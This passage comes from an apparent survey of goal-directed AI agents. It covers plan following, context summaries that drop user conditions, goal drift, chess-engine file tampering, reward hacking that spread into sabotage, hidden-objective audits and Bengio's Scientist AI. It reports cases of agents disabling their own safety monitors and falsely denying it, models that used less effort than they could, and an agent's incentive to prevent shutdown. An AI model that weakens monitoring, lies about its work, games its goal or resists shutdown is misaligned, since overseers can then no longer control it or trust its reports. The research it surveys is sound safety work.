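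- **Hierarchical:** divide the task into subgoals and give each to a worker.
- **Search:** write several plans, try them all and let a judge pick the best result.

The model then wrote a plan of that kind, which went into the prompt of an ordinary ReAct agent. A program compared the plan with the agent's actions and counted the plan as followed if the agent carried out every step the program could score, in the planned order. The agent could take any number of extra actions between steps.

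Depending on the model, agents kept to the plan in 22–27% of runs on household tasks in a text game, only 12–25% on software repairs, and 28–45% and 42–68% on two sets of web-browsing tasks. They kept to longer plans much less often. In the household game, the three models kept to an average of 41% of plans with four or five steps but only 12% of those with six or seven. If each step had the same chance of being skipped, the second figure should have been about 28%, so the extra steps alone don't explain the drop. Another reason may be that harder tasks need longer plans.

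These percentages depend on a loose notion of keeping a plan. Two people who judged 100 of the household runs agreed only weakly (κ = 0.35, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), and the program's judgments matched theirs about as well. Leaving a plan can also be sensible. If the plan is to look for a mug in the cupboard and the agent sees one on the table, it should take that one.

Oota and colleagues then built a separate program, or *executor*, for each kind of plan. The hierarchical executor, for example, sends out the declared subgoals one by one, so the model can't decide to skip any. The table shows the percentage of tasks that DeepSeek-V4-Flash completed. "Matching executor" means the model chose the kind of plan and the executor for that kind ran it. In the last column, every task in a benchmark used the kind of plan that worked best on that benchmark.

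| Benchmark | No plan | Plan in the prompt | Matching executor | Best single kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 44.0 | 48.0 | 72.1 | 91.8 (search) |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 38.4 | 36.0 | 41.5 | 44.2 (hierarchical) |
| WebArena (web tasks) | 45.5 | 47.2 | 46.0 | 58.0 (search) |
| Mind2Web (web tasks) | 5.8 | 3.8 | 5.1 | 5.7 (search) |

Putting a plan in the prompt hardly helped, and it slightly hurt results on two benchmarks. Compared with having no plan, using the matching executor made a large difference in the household game, a modest one on software repairs, and none on the web tasks. The search executor reached 91.8% partly because it tries several plans and keeps the best. The hierarchical executor still reached 84.0% without trying alternative plans.

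Following a plan closely isn't enough to produce the gains. The predefined executor follows its plan most rigidly, yet it completed only 55.6% of the household tasks, fewer than any of the other three. A second model rated the quality of DeepSeek's plans in the ReAct prompts at an average of 2.84 out of 3, but the agent succeeded less than half the time. Across the household tasks, a plan's quality score was almost unrelated to success.

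The models were also poor at choosing a kind of plan. Showing them a few examples usually improved their choices, by up to 16 percentage points. But choosing better may not help much, because three more tries with the best single kind of plan recovered nearly all the benefit of choosing the ideal kind for each task. A developer could reasonably pick one kind of plan that suits the work and put the remaining effort into retries.

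### What a summary leaves out

A long task may exceed the maximum context length. Harnesses often deal with this by asking the model to summarise the older messages, then replacing them with the summary. Anything the summary omits no longer affects what the agent does.

Suppose the booking agent has exchanged 80 messages about an expired card, a new card and a rising fare. A summary might include that the user wants a return flight to Lisbon on 14 May for under £200 and that the new card works, but omit that the flight must land before noon. Working from that summary, the agent then buys a £90 flight that lands at three in the afternoon. It can't notice and fix the mistake, because the flight meets every condition in the summary.

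Repeated summaries make it more likely that a condition will be lost. If each summary had a 95% chance of preserving a given condition, the condition would survive ten summaries about 60% of the time. Instructions that a user adds halfway through are especially likely to be lost, because many harnesses keep the system prompt word for word and summarise only what follows.

Summarising might also reduce drift. If imitation of past behaviour is a main cause, a summary that states the goal and the current holdings, without 30 quarters of bad trades, gives the model less to imitate. But a summary saying that the fund "has been moving towards environmental shares" could still lead the model to continue the pattern. The trading experiments used histories that accumulate in the context, so they don't show which effect is stronger.

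Restating the goal is the easiest remedy. Arike and colleagues' stronger prompt shows that wording can matter a great deal, but the newer models gained less when Menon and colleagues told them explicitly that the whole budget, including shares they already held, had to serve the goal. With this instruction, GPT-5-mini went from imperfect to consistently correct behaviour when taking over from GPT-4o-mini, but most other models improved slightly or not at all, and Gemini 2.5 Flash drifted marginally more. Restating the goal helps an agent that is unsure what the goal requires, but does little for one that already states the goal correctly and then fails to sell the shares.

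Storing the goal outside the context, as Codex does, protects its wording from a bad summary but doesn't guarantee that the model will act on it. Qwen3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued to pursue the old goal even though their system prompts contained the new one in full.

Checking progress against the goal catches failures that the other remedies miss, as long as the agent doesn't decide when to check. The agents that Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues tested rarely checked when the choice was left to them. Software can trigger the checks more reliably. In the trading simulation, it could compute the drift score after every quarter and list the shares the agent still had to sell. Before the booking agent pays, it could compare the destination, date, landing time and price with the user's original request. This works for conditions written in a form that a program can test, and so far agents are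 weakest on work without such conditions.

### When to give up the goal

All these remedies make an agent keep its goal, but people sometimes want it to change course. Rao and Georgeff's open-minded agent can also drop a goal that is no longer wanted. The agents that kept seeking profit after their instructions changed failed to do this, though they would have scored perfectly on a measure of loyalty to the original goal.

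The danger is clearer in the hospital simulation, where the agent's assigned goal was to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, whatever their condition. Each critically ill patient had a 20% chance of dying at every step, so one who waited five steps had only a 33% chance of surviving. Messages from the administration urged the agent to treat the sickest first. Most of the newer models drifted little from the assigned goal. That counts as success in this experiment, but a hospital would have good reason to want a system that questioned the order or called a person.

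Menon and colleagues warn that agents which resist drift may also be harder to correct, and could pursue a harmful goal more steadily. But an agent can resist pressure and still accept a legitimate change. GPT-5.1 ignored the emails and articles, recovered from another agent's drift, and switched goals immediately when the system prompt changed. An agent should accept a new goal only from someone with the authority to change it. It shouldn't redirect the fund because of an investor's email, but it should cancel the flight when the user asks, even if the request arrives in the same context as a thousand other messages. A harness can make clear who has that authority by accepting goal changes only through a channel that outsiders can't write to.

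An impossible goal is harder to handle because nobody may announce that it is impossible. An agent that overestimates its chances will keep trying, and o1-preview missed most of the impossible Blocksworld tasks. Even a possible goal may cost more than it is worth. If p is the chance that one more attempt succeeds, v is the value of success and c is the cost of the attempt, the agent should continue only if:

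- p × v > c

Suppose the booking agent has found nothing under £200. Another round of searching costs 50p in tokens and has a 1% chance of finding a fare that would save the user £30. The expected gain is only 30p, so the agent should stop and report what it found. The £40 it may already have spent on searching makes no difference, since stopping won't bring it back. The chance of success is hard to estimate, and a model's own estimate may be far too high. A fixed budget limits the loss without requiring an estimate, but it may also end a run that was about to succeed.

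## Specifying the right goal and checking which goal is pursued

An agent that keeps to its goal through a long task and drops it when the user cancels can still do something the user would never have wanted. The written goal may leave out something that matters. Training may have given the agent a different goal from the one in its instructions. Or the agent may pursue the right goal by means that nobody authorised. These problems need different remedies, since rewriting the goal can repair an omission but may have no effect on an agent that is pursuing a different goal.

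### Goals that leave something out

In *Demonstrating Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2025), Bondarenko and colleagues told language models to win against a strong chess engine and let them run commands on the computer that hosted the game. Some reasoning models, including OpenAI's o1-preview and DeepSeek-R1, tampered with the game's files instead of trying to win on the board. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did this only after the researchers told them that normal play would not work. The researchers stated the goal as winning, without adding "by legal moves", which a person would take for granted.

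Adding the missing words fixes that goal, but only after someone notices they are missing. The same objection applies to LeCun's hand-written cost function. The Lisbon booking request is also incomplete, because a £60 flight that leaves at three in the morning and involves two changes would meet every condition the user typed.

A training reward can have similar gaps, and these affect every user. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model flatter people and agree with them too readily. OpenAI partly blamed a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users can give a thumbs-up to an answer they like even if it isn't good for them.

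### Goals that training instils by accident

Even a correct reward can teach the wrong goal. In a 2022 experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to collect a coin in a video game. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent often ran past the coin to the end, still jumping skilfully over obstacles. Getting the coin and going right had always earned the same reward, so the agent had not learned which one the researchers intended. Researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation*. It differs from goal drift because the agent has the wrong goal before the task begins.

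The clearest recent case in a language model is less pure because the reward was also flawed. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) gave a model documents about ways to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning on real tasks from Anthropic's training, where cheating could earn the reward. The model learned to cheat, as expected. It also began to sabotage code and reason about harmful aims in quite different situations, although no reward had encouraged either.

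The reward in this experiment was also faulty because it rewarded cheating, so the result reflects both an incomplete goal and misgeneralisation. The researchers ran another version in which the training instructions described cheating as acceptable. That model still learned to cheat, but the wider misbehaviour largely disappeared. Two models rewarded for the same behaviour can therefore develop different tendencies, depending on what the behaviour meant in context.

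### The right goal by unauthorised means

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. It scrapped the release over concerns that researchers raised during internal testing, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the company found high levels of deception. The model was also willing to go beyond its original request without asking for further directions.

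The following month, OpenAI disclosed two incidents with agents already in use at the company. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that both agents weakened safety monitoring while doing routine coding jobs. Each had considered whether to preserve the safeguards, then treated ordinary instructions as permission to weaken them. One later falsely told its user that it had not removed the monitor.

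The mildest reading is that these agents pursued the right goal but overstepped its limits. OpenAI suggested that the behaviour could be "benign" over-persistence, but said it had no satisfying explanation. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) adds that the company had not determined whether the agents were overzealous in following instructions or had a tendency to evade monitoring. If they had such a tendency, the problem would come from their training, and clearer instructions might not fix it. The false denial makes the mild reading harder to accept, though a model can also misreport its work by mistake.

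### Was the outcome intended?

A definition of intention can let researchers investigate this uncertainty by experiment. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) proposes that an agent intended to cause an outcome with its action if guaranteeing the same outcome under some other action would make that other action just as good for the agent.

In their example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. If Bob were certain to get the money anyway, he would have no reason to light the fire, so he intended to get the money. If Alice's car were certain to be destroyed anyway, he would still want to light the fire, so he did not intend to destroy the car. The definition therefore treats side effects, such as a booking agent using up the travel budget, as unintended, which is the result Cohen and Levesque wanted.

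Some actions have several reasons, none of them sufficient alone. Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to reduce her tax bill, and she would keep the money if she got only one of these benefits. Ward and colleagues therefore look for a set of outcomes that, if all were guaranteed, would make keeping the money just as good as giving it, and that would no longer do so if any outcome were removed. This set includes her three reasons but not the charity's newsletter, which she also receives. Finally, they exclude outcomes that happen by luck. If a spy's false signal never arrives and a submarine enters a minefield by chance, the spy did not intentionally cause it to do so.

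Under this definition, an agent also intends the intermediate steps toward its goal. A robot that fetches coffee intends to get the beans. If someone might switch it off first, it also intends to prevent that, even if no designer gave it a goal of staying on. It would skip either step if that step's result were guaranteed.

A developer could apply the test to an agent that removes its monitor by running the same coding job many times in a sealed-off environment. In half the runs, the agent would have good evidence that monitoring was off for this job no matter what it did. Suppose the agent removes the monitor in 30% of ordinary runs. If the rate falls to 2% when monitoring is already off, the agent probably removed the monitor to escape monitoring. If the rate stays at 30%, the agent was more likely just trying to finish the job. ABC News reports that OpenAI is developing evaluations of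 whether its models tend to evade monitoring.

The experiment works only if the agent believes the guarantee. Ward and colleagues illustrate mistaken belief with Louis, who sets out to kill his uncle and accidentally runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be the uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead but did not intend to kill him in that accident, because he didn't know who the pedestrian was. They prove that intentions inferred from behaviour match an agent's own reasons if the agent is robustly optimal and changes its behaviour only when it gains from the change. Language models are more erratic, so a developer would have to compare how often a behaviour occurs over many runs.

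### How hard an agent tries

An agent that fails at its stated goal may lack the ability, or it may not be using the ability it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate these by comparing an agent's results with what its own abilities allow:

- GD = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result)

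All three results are averages. A score of 1 means the agent uses its abilities fully, and 0 means it does no better than chance.

In one of their tasks, the model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. Each block is between 5 and 10 cm high, so two blocks picked at random make a tower of 15 cm on average. The model can measure a block any number of times, but each measurement has a random error of about 10%. Suppose a model measures well enough that its towers could average 17 cm, but they average only 16.2 cm. Its score is (16.2 − 15) / (17 − 15) = 0.6. A second model that builds the same towers, but measures so badly that 16.2 cm is the best average it could reach, scores 1.

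Everitt and colleagues tested each part of the task separately to find out what a model could do. They asked the model to estimate the height of a single block and recorded its errors. They then ran 10,000 simulations of an agent that made errors of the same size and always chose the two blocks it estimated to be tallest. Other tasks asked the model to divide blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, sometimes with distracting material from Wikipedia and a 20% chance that an action would go wrong.

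Most of the eight Google, OpenAI and Anthropic models tested in March and April 2025 fell short of full effort. All eight took fewer measurements per block when measuring was one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and then continued without taking more. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped a little, but it still performed well below its ability. The models ranked in roughly the same order on every task, which suggests that the score reflects a general trait of the model and not just its response to one prompt.

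The measure covers only the goal in the prompt. A model that learned in training to give short answers or finish quickly may take few measurements because it is pursuing that goal instead, and the score wouldn't show this. The measure also assumes that the model understands how the parts of a task fit together, though judging by the logs, these models nearly always did. The models tested are now old, and Everitt and colleagues could not test reasoning models properly because those kept making up the environment's replies.

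A high score isn't always desirable either. Everitt and colleagues point out that many ethical principles depend on an agent not using every means it has. For example, it is good to make money, but not by fraud. A chess agent that edits the board would score above 1 if the testers had counted only its skill at chess. Everitt and colleagues treat a score above 1 as a sign that the testers misjudged the agent's abilities. It could also be a warning that the agent had found a method the testers hadn't thought of.

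### Which goal predicts the behaviour

Another approach is to measure how well a proposed goal predicts what the agent does. This idea comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that we are justified in ascribing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict it. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns it into a measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG).

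To predict actions from a goal, they need to allow for agents that pursue it imperfectly. For every level of success, they take the most random behaviour that still achieves that level, which avoids assuming anything more about the agent. For a single decision, this gives each action d the probability:

- p_β(d) = exp(β × expected utility of d) / (the same expression summed over all possible actions)

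The number β describes how reliably the agent pursues the goal. At 0 it acts at random, and as β grows it almost always takes the best action. The score compares these predictions with pure guessing, using whichever β fits best:

- MEG = highest average, over all β, of [ log p_β(action taken) − log(1 / number of possible actions) ]

Suppose a mouse has cheese on its left or right and can see which. Getting the cheese has a utility of +1 and missing it −1. The mouse goes the right way 80% of the time. The best β is log 2, because that gives a probability of 2 / (2 + ½) = 0.8 for moving towards the cheese. With natural logarithms, the score is:

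- 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 − log 0.5 = −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19

A mouse that always gets the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options, and a mouse that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because the cheese's location predicts its movements equally well. An agent that makes many decisions can score higher, since each decision adds evidence. The score is always 0 for a goal that the agent's actions can't affect.

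The two measures can score the same mouse differently. If the mouse always tries to reach the cheese but stumbles the wrong way one time in five, it gets the maximum score on Everitt and colleagues' measure, because it reaches the cheese as often as it is able to. Its MEG score is only 0.19. MEG therefore depends on ability as well as effort, but calculating it does not require estimating the mouse's abilities.

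MacDermott and colleagues also extend the method to cases where the goal is unknown, by searching a family of possible goals for the one that best predicts the system's behavior. They suggest using this when, for example, someone suspects that a recommender system is trying to change its users' preferences but does not know in what way. However, if the cheese is always beside a lamp, "reach the cheese" and "reach the lamp" get identical scores, and the only way to tell the goals apart is to move one of the objects. The coin at the end of the level posed the same problem.

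### What behaviour cannot settle

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) prove in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* that this difficulty remains even under generous assumptions. They assume that observers know what an AI system is trying to maximise, that the system always chooses what it expects to be best, and that it correctly predicts the effects of its actions in the environment where the observers watch it. They then ask what the observers can say about its choices after the environment changes.

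Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. The patient's blood pressure, which is good in 40% of cases, also affects recovery. The hospital wants to use the AI for patients who take a second drug that keeps their blood pressure good. The table shows the chance of recovery under two models of the disease, either of which the AI might have learned. The percentages follow from the equations in the example.

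| Situation | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Original patients, either model | 40% | 60% |
| With the second drug, first model | 20% | 80% |
| With the second drug, second model | 80% | 40% |

The two models make the same predictions about everything observed so far, including the correlation between blood pressure and recovery, so watching the AI treat the original patients cannot show which model it has learned. With the second drug, an AI with the first model would choose treatment B, and an AI with the second model would choose A.

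Sometimes observers can rule out a choice. In this simple case, where the AI knows nothing else about the patient, the least by which it could prefer B to A is:

- P(good pressure and recovery, with B) + P(good pressure and no recovery, with A) − 1

If this is above zero, the AI will never choose A for the new patients. Here it is 0.4 + 0.2 − 1 = −0.4, so observers can't rule A out. If good blood pressure had been much more common, the result might have been 0.8 + 0.5 − 1 = 0.3, and observers could have ruled A out. Behaviour during testing is therefore a better guide to a new situation if similar situations were common in the tests. Watching the AI in several environments also narrows the possibilities. But Bellot and colleagues prove that observers can't rule anything out if they know only that something about blood pressure will change, and not how.

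This doesn't contradict the theorem by Richens and colleagues that a capable agent's choices reveal its world model. That theorem assumes someone can set the agent as many goals as they like in one unchanging environment, while Bellot and colleagues' observers can only watch the agent and have to predict what happens after the environment changes.

Observers of a real language model don't know its goal for certain either. Bellot and colleagues consider an AI that has learned to maximise a stand-in for recovery, such as its own idea of health. If nobody knows how the stand-in relates to recovery, observers can't infer anything from the AI's record about its preferences in the new situation. If the two usually agree, observers can still draw some weaker conclusions. Bellot and colleagues discuss this case only in theory, and they suggest that knowledge of an AI's internal workings could narrow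 the possibilities further.

### Auditing a model for a hidden objective

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tested whether people could find a goal that a model was trying to conceal in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku to please reward models that it believed had odd preferences, which was also the aim of one of the models in the Jacobian lens tests. The model learned about these preferences from invented documents, and further training taught it to exploit most of the preferences without admitting that it was doing so. It also exploited the ones it had read about but hadn't been trained to exploit, so it had learned something more general than a list of habits.

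Four teams then had three days to investigate the model without knowing its objective. Three teams had its weights and training data, and all three found the objective. They questioned the model, searched the training data for suspicious documents and, in some cases, examined features inside the network. The fourth team could only send the model prompts and read its replies, and it did not find the objective.

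This agrees with Bellot and colleagues' theorems, but one team with limited access is too few to show that access made the difference. The test was also easier than a real audit because the invented documents described the odd preferences in plain English, so auditors could find them by searching the training data. The data would contain no such description of a goal that arose by accident, like running to the right, and the auditors might not suspect that there was anything to find. Methods that read activations, such as the Jacobian lens, could help here, provided the auditors also check that what they read affects what the model does.

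### Replacing the goal, or building systems without one

Some researchers propose finding the goal inside a system and changing it. The alignment researcher John Wentworth called this idea "retarget the search" in a 2022 forum post, *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*. He argued that a system that can solve many kinds of problem probably contains a general search process, which must take its target as an input because subgoals keep changing. Someone who books a flight and then packs a suitcase uses the same ability to plan with a different target each time. Wentworth also expects a capable system to have internal versions of concepts that people use, such as what its user wants. If researchers could find both the search process and the right concept, they could make that concept the target of the search.

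This would bypass goal misgeneralisation, because developers would no longer have to hope that training had produced the right goal. But it depends on the target being in one place. So far the evidence for that is strongest in systems that engineers designed that way, such as the robot planners that work towards a photograph. In the grid world, Arghal and colleagues could read the goal square from a language model's activations but found no compact place to change it. These results on a small model don't refute Wentworth's argument, which is about more capable systems that may come to rely more on general search.

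Yoshua Bengio thinks that advanced AI systems should not have goals of their own. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), he and his colleagues argue that an agent with almost any goal has reason to protect itself and gain influence. A robot told to fetch coffee, for example, has reason to stop someone from switching it off. The better the agent plans, the more dangerous even a small mistake in its goal becomes. The agent still has these incentives even if people can read the part of the system that holds its goal.

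They propose a *Scientist AI*, which explains and predicts but doesn't act to bring anything about. One component generates theories that could explain the available data. Another combines these theories to answer questions, giving more weight to the more likely ones, and expresses its answers as probabilities. Such a system could help human scientists. It could also supervise an agent by estimating the chance that each proposed action would cause harm and blocking the action if that chance exceeds a limit.

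Combining theories matters for this last use. Suppose the Scientist AI assigns a 60% probability to a theory on which an action has a 0.1% chance of causing serious harm, and 40% to a theory on which the chance is 5%. The combined estimate is 0.6 × 0.1% + 0.4 × 5%, or about 2.1%. A 1% limit would block the action, but a system that used only the most probable theory would allow it.

One objection is that any good predictor could easily be turned into an agent. A harness could repeatedly ask it which action would most probably lead to a given result and carry out the answer, and companies have strong commercial reasons to do this. Bengio and colleagues accept that a system without goals can become part of one that has them, so they want limits on how people deploy it as well as on how they build it. Those who favour explicit goals can reply that agents are already in wide use. OpenAI's agents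 weakened their monitoring although nobody had given them a separate component for goals, so leaving out such a component does not prevent the danger and may only make the goal harder to find.

Bengio's side can answer that retargeting works only if developers can find the true goal in every system they release. The hidden-objective audit suggests that this is hard even when people know there is something to look for. A thief or a careless employee can also replace the target. And retargeting does not help with an incomplete goal, since someone still has to choose the new target. Wentworth would start with something more modest than all of human values, such as following the user's instructions, but instructions can also be incomplete, as "win at chess" was.

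The proposals could be combined. An agent could hold a goal that its user can read and change, while a separate predictor without goals checked each action before it happened. The check would catch some unauthorised actions that the agent's goal failed to rule out, such as weakening a monitor to finish a coding job. But the designers would still have to define harm, and the predictor would approve harmful actions that their definition left out.
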